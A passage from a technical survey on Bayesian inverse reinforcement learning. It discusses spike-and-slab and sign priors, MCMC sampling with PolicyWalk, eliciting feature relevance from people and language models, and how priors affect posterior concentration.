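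The robot can average the weights in the same way. The posterior mean of a weight is its inclusion probability times its mean when the feature is relevant. For clearance with a symmetric slab, this is 0.32 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05. The small detour described earlier is worthwhile only if the clearance weight is above 0.1, so the robot skips it with the symmetric slab and takes it with the positive slab, where the posterior mean is 0.16. If the robot dropped every feature with an inclusion probability below one half, it would skip the detour in both cases and would no longer be guaranteed the lowest expected loss.

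Averaging also reduces the bias from long lists of helpful-sounding features. For the twenty irrelevant features in the earlier example, a flat prior over positive weights overstated the reward of a route with one more unit of each by 9 units, and an exponential prior with λ = 1 overstated it by 7. With the half-normal slab and even prior odds that each feature is relevant, the bias is about 3.4, less than half of either. If designers are willing to assume that each feature has only a 10% chance of being relevant, it falls to about 0.8.

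### Spikes in studies of human choice

Marketing researchers have applied this kind of prior to preference weights since at least 2006. In *Models for Heterogeneous Variable Selection* (2006), Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell argued that people may value only a few of a product's benefits, or attend to only some of the information about it. They let each person's weight on an attribute be either zero or a draw from a normal distribution, and fitted the model to choices between products.

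Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *Heterogeneous variable selection in nonlinear panel data models*, replaced the normal slab with a flexible mixture of normals. They applied it to an experiment in which 3,545 people each made 18 choices between two meals. For each attribute, the Beta prior in their model describes the share of people who care about it, whereas the one above describes the share of attributes that one person cares about.

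In the group that saw four attributes, the estimated shares were 96% for health, 87% for price, 84% for taste and 67% for cooking time. The model used a single indicator for all levels of an attribute, so price could not be relevant at 2 euros but irrelevant at 10. A single indicator also suits a clearance reward with ordered levels.

The spike improved prediction modestly. Castelein and colleagues held back two choices per person and compared their model with the same mixture without a spike. The average log Bayes factors in favour of the spike were 1.1, 0.9 and 6.4 in the three groups of respondents. They count anything above 1.1 as sufficient evidence. Replacing a single normal slab with the mixture helped more, with log Bayes factors of 12.3, 8.2 and 10.8. It also lowered the share of weights judged to be zero in the second group from 54% to 26%.

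In their simulations, a few choices revealed little about one person. Each simulated person made 20 choices, and 10% of the weights were truly zero. On average, the posterior gave those weights a 24% chance of being zero, compared with 6% for the others. Inclusion probabilities can be fairly precise for a population even when they remain uncertain for its members.

A zero weight in such a study can mean that someone is indifferent to an attribute or that they did not look at it. The difference matters for reward inference, since a person who overlooks sodium on a menu may still want to avoid it. Allowing for ignored attributes can also change practical conclusions. *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation* (Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues, 2009) found that doing so in an Irish survey improved the fit and substantially changed the estimated value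 of the landscapes. Cost was probably one of the ignored attributes.

### The nearest relatives in inverse reinforcement learning

No published IRL method seems to put a spike-and-slab prior on the weights of a fixed list of features. Using one in IRL borrows the construction from regression and choice modelling, and direct evidence that it helps is lacking.

Some methods place a spike on something other than the reward weights. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives every transition a fixed prior probability of zero reward and divides the remaining probability equally among the other possible values, so the prior is for sparse rewards rather than sparse weights. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) applies a spike-and-slab prior to multi-stage decision rules, so its inclusion probabilities concern which variables a decision should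 depend on rather than what anyone values.

The closest related method is in Choi and Kim's (2013) *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The designers supply a list of yes-or-no "atomic" features, such as "on a highway" and "turning left". The method combines these into composite features using "and" and "not", and the reward is linear in the composites. Each atomic feature has an indicator for whether it is in use, and the share in use has a Beta prior. A feature whose indicator is 0 appears in no composite. An Indian buffet process prior leaves the number of composites open and lets them share atomic features.

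Choi and Kim first tested their method on Levine and colleagues' grid of coloured objects, where only two of the colours affect the reward. It described the reward with four composite features, while an earlier feature-construction method used 21, although two of the four involved a third, irrelevant colour. Its policies were about as good as GPIRL's when the demonstrations were optimal and better when 20% of the actions were exploratory. In a highway simulator, GPIRL did slightly better.

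Choi and Kim also learned the preferences of San Francisco taxi drivers from 500 trips over a network of 20,531 road segments. They required every weight to be negative, so this test combined relevance with a sign constraint. Five-fold cross-validation gave the following accuracies. Route accuracy is the share of the distance on correctly predicted roads.

| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
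|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, all atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable weights, all atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim, most probable sample | 86.2% | 48.4% |
| Choi and Kim, posterior mean | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The gain over ordinary Bayesian IRL is small but exceeds the reported standard errors. It could come from the composite features, the sparsity or both. Averaging over feature sets made almost no difference here.

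The negative weights give each road segment a negative reward, so that the best plan is to reach the destination. They do not mean that drivers dislike everything on the list. Primary streets had a weight of −0.11 and highways −0.27, which Choi and Kim read as a preference for primary streets on these short trips. To express that preference in the prior, a designer would need to constrain the difference between the two weights, since both have the same sign.

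### Selecting features without a posterior

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) instead use a statistical test to select features for robot control. Their candidates are every state variable and every product of two state variables. They estimate each demonstrated trajectory's probability from how often the demonstrations visit its states. Under the maximum entropy model of behaviour, a trajectory's log-probability rises linearly with its reward, so they rank the features by how well each one predicts the log-probability. They then use maximum entropy IRL to fit weights for the top features.

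They tested the method on three simulated tasks and scored the learned policies by the true reward. The difference was clearest in balancing a pole on a cart, where feature selection scored 454.9 out of 500, compared with 114.7 for using all the candidate features and 92.9 for a hand-picked set. On the other two tasks, selection did about as well as using every feature, scoring −216.8 against −220.8 on swinging up a pendulum and −134.6 against −132.3 on a two-link arm. Including irrelevant features can therefore seriously harm the learned policy, but it does not always do so.

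A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added products of three variables and moved to four simulated walking and running robots. The learned rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for neural rewards from adversarial methods, which train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. On the two-legged walker, the selected features scored 3,108, the better adversarial method 1,856, a random subset of the candidate features 46, and the expert 4,242.

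The test evaluates one feature at a time, so it can select several features that carry the same information and miss one that matters only in combination with others. It also treats states that the expert visits often as rewarding, though some may only lie on the way to rewarding ones. Its scores rank the rejected features but, unlike inclusion probabilities, do not give the probability that a feature matters.

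### Sampling with PolicyWalk

Most of these posteriors have no closed form, so designers usually approximate them with samples. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible rewards that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir introduced a version for IRL called PolicyWalk:

1. Start at a random point on a grid of rewards and compute the optimal policy π.
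2. Propose a neighbouring point at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under the proposed reward if the agent follows π afterwards.
4. If some action is now better than the one π chooses, update the policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
5. Move to the proposed reward with probability min(1, r), where r is its posterior density divided by that of the current reward. Otherwise stay, and keep the old policy.
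6. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The sampler uses only the ratio r of posterior densities, so the normalising constant cancels. The method saves time because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy π the same or nearly the same. While π stays the same, the action values are linear in the reward. For a reward with k features and weights w, the value of an action is w·μ, where μ holds the discounted feature totals from taking the action and then following π. The sampler can store these totals and update each value with k multiplications.

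Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior over rewards between −R_max and R_max, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, where N is the number of states. The bound requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards.

However, scaling the rewards down while keeping β fixed changes the model by making the person less reliable. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, no two actions differ in value by more than 20/N. In a problem with 1,000 states and two actions, the person would choose the better action at most 50.5% of the time. Raising β in proportion to N restores the person's reliability, but then the bound's factor of exp(4βN·R_max/(1 − γ)) grows exponentially with N. The theorem therefore guarantees fast mixing, meaning that the walk's position soon barely depends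 on where it started, only when single actions carry little information.

The walk may still work well in practice. On a 16-state problem, Ramachandran and Amir plotted the sampled rewards beside the true rewards that produced the same trajectory, and the two looked alike.

### Other priors and positive weights

The same walk works for continuous priors on the weights if the sampler proposes small random changes to w and includes the prior in the ratio r. A soft sign prior multiplies r by p/(1 − p) when a weight moves from the unexpected sign to the expected one. With a horseshoe prior, the sampler must update the scales as well as the weights. With a Dirichlet prior, the sampler can walk over k gamma variables and divide them by their sum to get the weights.

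The simplest way to keep weights positive is to reject any proposal that makes one negative. After a rejection, the sampler has to record the current weights again as a sample. If it instead redraws until a proposal is allowed, it will underrepresent weights near zero unless it corrects the acceptance ratio. Rejection is slow when the sampler changes many small weights at once, because few proposals keep them all positive, so it is better to change one weight at a time.

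Another option is to sample u = log w, which can take any real value. A step that doubles a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 is then as large as one from 1 to 2. The change of variable multiplies the density by w, so the sampler has to target p(D | w)·p(w)·w. Leaving out the last factor is equivalent to dividing the prior by w. Under a half-normal or exponential prior, the resulting density has infinite mass near zero, and the walk drifts towards ever smaller weights.

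For yes-or-no features, a different choice model avoids rejections. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) covers models in which the odds of choosing option A over option B equal the total weight of the features only A has, divided by the total weight of the features only B has. All the weights are positive, and Gibbs sampling can draw them directly, taking each unknown from its exact distribution given the rest. But this model cannot represent amounts such as metres of clearance.

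### Add, drop and change moves

A log transform cannot reach zero, and a small random change almost never lands exactly on it. A sampler for the spike-and-slab prior therefore keeps a list of the features currently in the reward and their weights, and uses three kinds of move. At each step it picks one of the k features at random.

If the feature is out, the sampler proposes to add it with a weight from the slab. The slab density appears in both the prior and the proposal, so it cancels, leaving

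r = [ p(D | new w) / p(D | old w) ] × (a + M) / (b + k − 1 − M),

where M is the number of other features in the reward. If the feature is in, the sampler proposes to drop it, and the second fraction turns upside down. Between these moves it makes small changes to the weights that are in. With a positive slab, additions are always positive, and the sampler rejects changes that would make a weight negative. A feature's inclusion probability is the share of recorded samples that contain it.

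For clearance alone, with even prior odds, the sampler accepts a proposal to add it about 90% of the time if the proposed weight is 0.5, but only 4% of the time if it is 1.5. When the data are strong, most draws from the slab are useless. If the standard error were 0.05, fewer than one draw in twenty would fall within one standard error of the estimate. Castelein and colleagues criticize Gilbride and colleagues' sampler for this problem, since it also proposes weights from the prior. One remedy is to propose weights from a normal curve fitted to the likelihood and adjust r accordingly.

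Choi and Kim's sampler follows the same pattern. It updates the indicators one at a time, then updates the negations and the membership of each composite feature, then proposes new composites, and finally updates the weights. Their printed formula for the indicators counts one unused feature too many, which is equivalent to raising b by one and makes the prior slightly sparser.

### What sampling costs

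An alternative to sampling is to calculate the probability of every subset of features. At a millisecond per subset, this would take 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. MCMC avoids this by mostly visiting the probable subsets. Castelein and colleagues report that their sampler, which draws each indicator together with its weight, works with up to 50 or 100 variables.

The posterior can be calculated exactly when the evidence on each weight is separate, as it would be if every comparison varied only one feature. The features are then independent given q, so their inclusion probabilities can be calculated on a grid of values of q and averaged. Van Erven and Szabo handled 100,000 unknowns this way within half an hour on a laptop. They also checked Gibbs sampling and variational inference against exact answers and found both accurate to surprisingly few decimal places.

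When inference uses demonstrations, repeated planning usually takes most of the computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses 100 sweeps over the states for each calculation. A building with 1,000 cells and five actions would therefore require 500,000 action-value updates per proposal, or 50 billion for 100,000 proposals. The taxi study was even harder because each destination created a separate planning problem.

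One way to reduce this cost is to work backwards. Finding optimal action values from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from the action values takes a single step:

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[ max Q⋆(s′, b) ],

with the maximum over the next action b. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples action values for this reason. The approach is less convenient for sparse weights, because an arbitrary set of action values will rarely correspond to a reward that is linear in a few features. Bajgar and colleagues replace sampling with variational inference.

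Correlated features slow the sampler. Suppose the designers record clearance from people and corridor width, and the two rise and fall together so closely that the data determine only the sum of their weights, estimated at 2 with a standard error of 0.5. With standard normal slabs and a 10% prior chance of relevance for each, the posterior gives 45% to clearance alone, 45% to width alone, 8% to both and 2% to neither. A sampler with only add, drop and change moves can switch between the two likely explanations only by passing through "both" or "neither", which are unlikely. A short run may never make that switch, and would then report one feature as almost certainly relevant and the other as almost certainly irrelevant.

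A swap move, which drops one feature and gives its weight to the other, solves the problem for this pair. Larger groups of related features need more complex moves. Running several walks from different starting sets helps reveal the problem, because stuck walks will give different estimates of the inclusion probabilities.

Samplers for choice models often introduce a hidden utility for every choice to simplify the other updates. Castelein and colleagues advise against this with a spike-and-slab prior because it makes mixing worse. While a feature is excluded, the sampler draws utilities that do not depend on it, and those utilities then make the sampler less likely to include the feature at the next step.

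They also describe a check that would work for IRL, which is to draw weights from the prior, simulate choices with those weights, run the sampler on those choices, and repeat many times. If the code is correct, the pooled posterior samples have the same distribution as the prior. For a spike-and-slab prior with a = b = 1, each feature should then be in the reward in half of the pooled samples.

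## Getting signs and relevance from people, language models and demonstrations

A soft sign prior needs a probability that the expected sign is right, and a spike-and-slab prior needs a probability that each feature matters. Designers can supply these probabilities themselves, ask other people or a language model, or look for evidence in demonstrations. All of these sources are sometimes wrong, so an answer's weight should depend on how often such answers are right.

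### From an answer to a probability

Suppose an informant says "this matters" with probability h about a relevant feature and with probability f about an irrelevant one. By Bayes' rule, that answer multiplies the odds of relevance by h/f, while "this does not matter" multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). With h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the factors are 4.5 and 0.125. If clearance starts at even odds, its inclusion probability becomes 0.82 after the first answer or 0.11 after the second. The robot's sixteen comparisons, which multiplied the odds by 0.48, then lower these probabilities to 0.68 and 0.06.

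When an informant says that more of a feature is better, designers can put a soft sign prior on the feature's weight, using the informant's accuracy as p, the probability that the weight is positive. They can estimate this accuracy by asking about features whose signs they already know. If 18 of 20 answers are right, and every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the next answer has a 19/22 ≈ 86% chance of being right. A hard constraint would treat that answer as certain, so later data could not correct a mistake.

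Ten identical answers from one language model to the same prompt are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions, because the model will probably repeat any mistake. A person's remark about clearance also adds little if it only summarizes comparisons already in the data.

Some answers fit better as likelihood terms, because their reliability depends on the size of the weight. Suppose two routes differ by one unit of clearance, and someone says which clearance they prefer. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to that feature alone gives

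P(person prefers the roomier clearance | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_f w)),

where β_f is the rationality parameter for questions about features. If the weight is near zero, the answer is close to a coin toss. With the robot's evidence and a flat prior, the answer "the roomier one" raises the probability of a positive weight from 0.655 to 0.74 at β_f = 1, and to 0.93 at β_f = 10.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

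Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two trajectories of a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. Their model of the second answer is

P(person names feature j | w) ∝ exp( β_f wⱼ |Δⱼ| ),

where Δⱼ is the difference between the two trajectories in feature j. A person is therefore more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the trajectories.

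As printed, the formula makes sense only for oriented features. If a weight is strongly negative, wⱼ|Δⱼ| is too, so the model predicts that people will almost never name the feature they dislike most. The formula that Basu and colleagues used to estimate β_f avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the whole product. Naming a feature is then evidence that its weight is large in magnitude, and the choice of trajectory provides the evidence about its sign.

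They also mention a version in which people can name only a feature that favours the trajectory they chose. If someone chose the roomier route and named clearance, the weight on clearance would have to be positive. A single answer would then impose a hard sign constraint, even if the person had misread the question.

In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated β_f at 3.8, but used a more cautious 2.5 in their noisy simulations. With seven features, if one contributes a unit of reward and the rest contribute nothing, people would name it 88% of the time at 3.8 and 67% of the time at 2.5. The 3.8 figure came from a few users and relied on estimates of their true weights, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy.

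The simulations covered 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. Adding the feature question brought the learned reward closer to the true one, whether answers were perfect or noisy. In a test with one true reward, letting simulated users say "I don't know" raised the probability on weights close to the truth from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the algorithm also anticipated these responses in choosing its queries, that probability fell to 0.23.

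In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each type and then judged the resulting driving in ten new situations. They chose the trajectory learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This is encouraging, but each query with a feature question collected two answers instead of one, so the study does not show that a feature question helps more than another comparison.

### Treating silence as irrelevance

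People who explain a choice usually mention only what mattered to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this to infer which features did not matter. They ask people to compare two options overall and on each feature, and to describe what decided the choice. If someone prefers a roomy route on grey floor to a tight one on blue floor and mentions only clearance, the method adds an invented comparison in which the floor colours are swapped but the preference stays the same.

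In a linear reward, this pulls the floor-colour weight towards zero. If c is the clearance weight, b is the weight on blue floor, and the routes differ by one unit of each feature, the two comparisons have the joint likelihood

1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − b))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c + b))).

This is highest at b = 0 for any c. So when the person doesn't mention a feature, that counts as evidence that the feature is irrelevant, but other comparisons can outweigh it. Peng and colleagues considered the stronger assumption that an unmentioned feature never matters, but assumed only that it did not matter for the values shown.

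The method creates a comparison for every combination of swaps, so with five unmentioned features one answer can become 32 comparisons, including the original. A Bayesian observer who treated them as independent would be far too confident about the clearance weight. Multiplying each comparison's log-likelihood by 1/32 would avoid this.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a mushroom-picking task with six features. In simulations, it learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, and the advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Rating every feature took participants longer than only comparing mushrooms, but adding descriptions did not significantly increase time or frustration. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. Participants also applied a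 reward function they had been given, so the study tested whether they could explain a known preference, not whether they understood their own preferences.

### When demonstrations neglect a feature

A demonstrator may neglect clearance because she does not care about it or because she is busy steering. To represent this, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter βⱼ alongside its weight wⱼ, so the demonstrations depend on the products βⱼwⱼ. A product of zero can mean indifference (wⱼ = 0) or inattention (βⱼ = 0).

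The method treats a feature as underspecified if it matters but the demonstrations provide little supervision for it. To find such features, the method measures how much each feature's total varies across demonstrations. People who attend to clearance, for example, should keep it within a fairly narrow range. To decide what counts as narrow, the method compares the observed variance with that of simulated demonstrators who either optimise the feature or ignore it.

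A feature can have high variance either because the demonstrator did not pay attention to it or because they do not care about it, so the method also asks a language model, GPT-5.2, which features matter for the task. It then requests more demonstrations that focus on the relevant features with high variance.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, telling participants which feature was underspecified improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward worsened by 0.016 when participants instead watched the robot's current behaviour, and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Part of the benefit came from the learning algorithm, which gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the named feature. With this weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

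### The informed prior

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to build a prior for learning from comparisons. They start with samples from the posterior given the demonstrations and fit a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They then change its mean and precision (the inverse of the covariance) separately for each group of features:

| Features | Prior mean | Prior precision |
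|---|---|---|
| Well taught (o) | μₒ | (Σₒₒ)⁻¹ |
| Underspecified (u) | 0 | 0 |
| Judged irrelevant (ε) | 0 | λⱼ = cⱼτ for each weight |

If m is the combined mean and Λ the combined precision matrix, the prior density is proportional to

exp( −½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m) ).

The prior keeps the means, variances and correlations from the demonstrations for the well-taught weights, but drops correlations between groups. A precision of zero makes the prior flat for an underspecified weight, so information about that weight has to come from the comparisons. The prior is still proper because the method limits the length of the weight vector to one.

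To identify irrelevant features, Merker and colleagues ask GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature matters. They classify a feature as irrelevant if most of the ten votes are "irrelevant", and set cⱼ to the fraction of votes that are. The scale τ is the median precision (1/variance) of the well-taught weights, so a unanimous vote gives an irrelevant weight about the same precision as a typical well-taught one.

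Suppose the well-taught weights have a standard deviation of 0.10, so τ = 100. If all ten votes are for floor colour being irrelevant, its weight also gets a standard deviation of 0.10. With six votes, the standard deviation is 0.13. With four, floor colour leaves the group, and its prior may become flat. Going from six votes to four can therefore change the prior far more than going from ten to six. A spike-and-slab prior could change more gradually if the votes were used to set its inclusion probability, after checking how often they are right.

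The prompt also includes an instruction to label a feature irrelevant if its effect is unclear. A vote for irrelevance can therefore reflect the language model's uncertainty about the effect, which is weak grounds for a narrow prior around zero.

The informed prior does not itself encode beliefs about the signs of the weights. In the coffee-carrying task, the designers know beforehand that the robot should stay away from the person. A soft sign prior on the underspecified weight could include that direction without making the weight's size more certain.

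### Gains with an accurate and a faulty diagnosis

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and a simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The robot then asked for comparisons, choosing each pair to be as informative as possible about the weights. The informed prior is most uncertain about underspecified weights, so this rule leads the robot to ask about them.

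The baseline used the posterior from the demonstrations unchanged. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior achieved 13.0% more normalised reward than the baseline after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene with two features underspecified, but the averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect. A version that only shrank the irrelevant weights also beat the baseline but did worse than the full prior, so removing misleading beliefs about neglected features accounts for much of the gain.

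The simulations include some wrong partitions, because the method had to infer which features the demonstrations had neglected. When it wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded a useful estimate, and the robot started with a lower reward than under the true partition. Comparisons could replace the lost information, but the average results still showed the setback. Merker and colleagues report no test in which they deliberately put a relevant feature in the irrelevant group. This mistake would be harder to correct, because the prior would be concentrated around zero instead of flat.

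In the user study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task, with and without the informed prior, and with and without an explanation of which feature to focus on. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The study used the true partition, simulated demonstrations, and preferences the researchers had stated in advance, so it measures the benefit of a correct diagnosis but not how often the diagnosis would be correct.

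Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The simulated person answered as if no other feature existed, so the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

### Masks as soft penalties

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to classify raw state components, such as the coordinates of a laptop, as relevant or irrelevant. The paper trains one neural reward function for many users, with the state and a written instruction as inputs. For each demonstration, GPT-4o receives the instruction and outputs a mask that labels every component.

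A simple way to use the mask is to replace irrelevant components with zeros. Masked IRL instead adds random noise to each irrelevant component, one at a time, and penalises any change in the reward:

loss = IRL loss + λ × Σ | r(state with component j changed) − r(state) |,

where the sum covers the states in the demonstrations and the components marked irrelevant.

In a linear reward, changing component j by ε changes the reward by wⱼε. Hwang and colleagues draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average penalty per state is |wⱼ|/2. This is an L1 penalty, or equivalently a Laplace prior, on only the components that the language model labels irrelevant. Strong evidence from demonstrations can overcome this penalty, whereas replacing a component with zero is the same as fixing its weight at zero regardless of the demonstrations.

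The experiments support the softer approach, the penalty. Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot handing over a mug, with preferences about up to five features, and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. With masks based on the true preferences, both approaches beat a baseline that used the instruction only as an input. With GPT-4o's masks, zeroing components performed poorly, especially as demonstrations increased, while the penalty still improved on the baseline. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

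Masked IRL reduced regret on a real robot by 59.4% relative to the baseline with the true masks, and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o. Regret is the gap in true reward between the chosen trajectory and the best one available. Mistakes in GPT-4o's masks therefore raised regret by about 36%. Hwang and colleagues report a single learned reward in each case, so the robot has no inclusion probabilities to indicate which masks may be wrong.

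### Choosing the features in advance

Language models can also propose the features themselves. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), in which one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, drop objectives that the available observations cannot measure, and write code for a small set of features. They also guess a plausible range for each feature's total.

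EARS then generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing totals from these ranges. It collects preferences between two outcomes at a time, which differ in at most two features, and fits a linear reward to those preferences. In the version with noisy preferences, the final fit has no penalty on the weights, so any sparsity comes from the choice of features.

The choice of features made a large difference when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two reward functions for giving insulin to a simulated patient. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement. Rewards learned from 2,000 noisy preferences scored 0.74 and 0.71 with the proposed features, but 0.44 and 0.07 with all the observation variables as features. They suggest that irrelevant variables made the algorithm waste questions on differences that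 did not matter.

These scores are probably optimistic because the simulated person judged invented outcomes using a reward that the researchers had fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories. A separate test avoided this by having a language model, Gemini 3, state preferences from a realistic description of the goals. For one of the insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.85, while asking the model to write the reward function directly scored 0.27. In a traffic task, however, EARS scored below the 0.27 from direct prompting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test human judges, who might struggle with invented outcomes or tire long before giving 2,000 answers.

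Leaving a feature off the list fixes its weight at zero, which is a stronger assumption than any sparse prior makes about the listed features. If the omitted feature matters, preferences over invented outcomes are unlikely to reveal it, because the judge sees only the totals of the listed features. A person judging real trajectories could react to something the designers forgot.

A prior for the remaining features should also account for how they were chosen. Suppose 6 of 300 candidates matter, and a language model keeps each relevant feature with probability 0.9 and each irrelevant one with probability 0.1. On average, it keeps about 35 features, of which about 16% matter, so the prior inclusion probability should rise from 2% to about 16%. If the errors are independent, there is also a 47% chance that at least one relevant feature is missing.

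### How often the judgments are wrong

Among these studies, only Hwang and colleagues measure the accuracy of relevance judgments directly, using precision (the share of components marked relevant that really are) and recall (the share of relevant components that the mask keeps). Some of their instructions were deliberately ambiguous, such as "Stay away", and GPT-5 tried to clarify them by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

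| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

For an instruction about the laptop, 6 of the 19 state components matter: three coordinates for the end of the arm and three for the laptop. If the same proportion mattered for every instruction, about 6% of the components marked irrelevant would actually matter, whether the instructions were ambiguous or clarified. Clarifying the instructions mainly removed irrelevant components from the mask, and recall fell slightly.

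Recall was perfect for clear instructions, but the ambiguity experiment used preferences about only one object at a time. The main experiment included preferences about several features, so recall may have been lower there. Hwang and colleagues suggest that zeroing components did badly in the main experiment because the masks had removed relevant ones, but their accuracy figures do not show how often this happened. The results also come from GPT-4o in one scene, and newer models may do better.

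The evidence about people is less precise. In the robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues, participants who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the underspecified feature, even though they knew all four goals. Basu and colleagues' β_f measures how well people's answers fit a model, but they did not independently check which feature was responsible. Peng and colleagues assigned the reward functions and could have checked people's descriptions against them, but they report only the quality of the learned rewards. For language models, neither of Merker and colleagues' papers gives an error rate for GPT-5.2's relevance judgments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assess the proposed features only through the final reward.

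None of these studies separately measures how often people or language models get a sign right. The closest figure comes from Hwang and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 successfully clarified ambiguous instructions 76.4% of the time. Some instructions left out the object, and others, such as "Table", left out the sign, meaning whether to stay close or keep away. Hwang and colleagues do not report results for the two types separately, and they counted a response as correct if any of its suggested instructions was right. If sign judgments were right 76.4% of the time, a judgment that more clearance is better would raise the probability of a positive clearance weight from 0.655 to 0.86.

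## How the priors change posterior concentration

A judgment about a sign can replace a lot of data. Without the judgment described above, designers would need about 100 comparisons beyond the original sixteen to reach a probability of 0.86, assuming the clearance estimate stayed at 0.2. How long this advantage lasts depends on posterior concentration, which is how posterior probability gathers around one value as data accumulate.

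### Rates and regimes

A posterior concentrates at the rate εₙ if the probability it places farther than a constant multiple of εₙ from the true weights tends to zero as the number of observations, n, grows. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any posterior that concentrates on the truth has such a rate. For a single weight the usual rate is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In the robot's comparisons, the standard error of a small weight is about 2/√n, or 0.5 for sixteen comparisons.

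Correct prior knowledge rarely changes the power of n in the concentration rate, but it can change the multiplier and how quickly that multiplier grows with the number of features k. The multiplier matters a great deal when there is little data. As data accumulate, the likelihood overwhelms any prior that allows the true weights, and the posteriors under different priors become nearly identical. The exception is a direction of weight space about which the data carry no information, where the posterior never concentrates and the prior's influence is permanent. One data set can combine all three cases. For example, a thousand comparisons may determine the speed weight precisely, leave the clearance weight uncertain, and carry no information about the floor colour weight.

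### The information in a sign

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In bits, it is the average of log₂ of the ratio of their densities, taken over the first distribution. Inside the orthant, the constrained density is 1/P(w ≥ 0 | D) times the unconstrained one, so the divergence is

−log₂ P(w ≥ 0 | D).

Before any data, a symmetric prior with independent weights gives each of the 2ᵏ orthants the same probability, so knowing k signs provides k bits of information. For twenty signs, this matches the earlier figure of about one draw in a million. A soft sign belief of 90% initially provides 0.53 bits.

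As comparisons accumulate, they make the constraint redundant. The table assumes that the clearance estimate stays at 0.2 and that the prior is flat.

| Comparisons | Probability of a positive weight | Bits left in the sign | Standard deviation without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.655 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.977 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.094 |
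| 1,600 | 0.99997 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These bits have a practical meaning. Suppose the robot predicts each answer before hearing it, and pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to the answer that came. By Bayes' rule, a robot that knows the signs pays less over the whole sequence than one with the symmetric prior, and the saving is

log₂ [ P(w ≥ 0 | D) / P(w ≥ 0) ].

This saving is k minus the bits left, so k signs can save at most k bits. For clearance, the sign saves 0.39 bits over the first 16 comparisons and 0.97 bits over the first 400.

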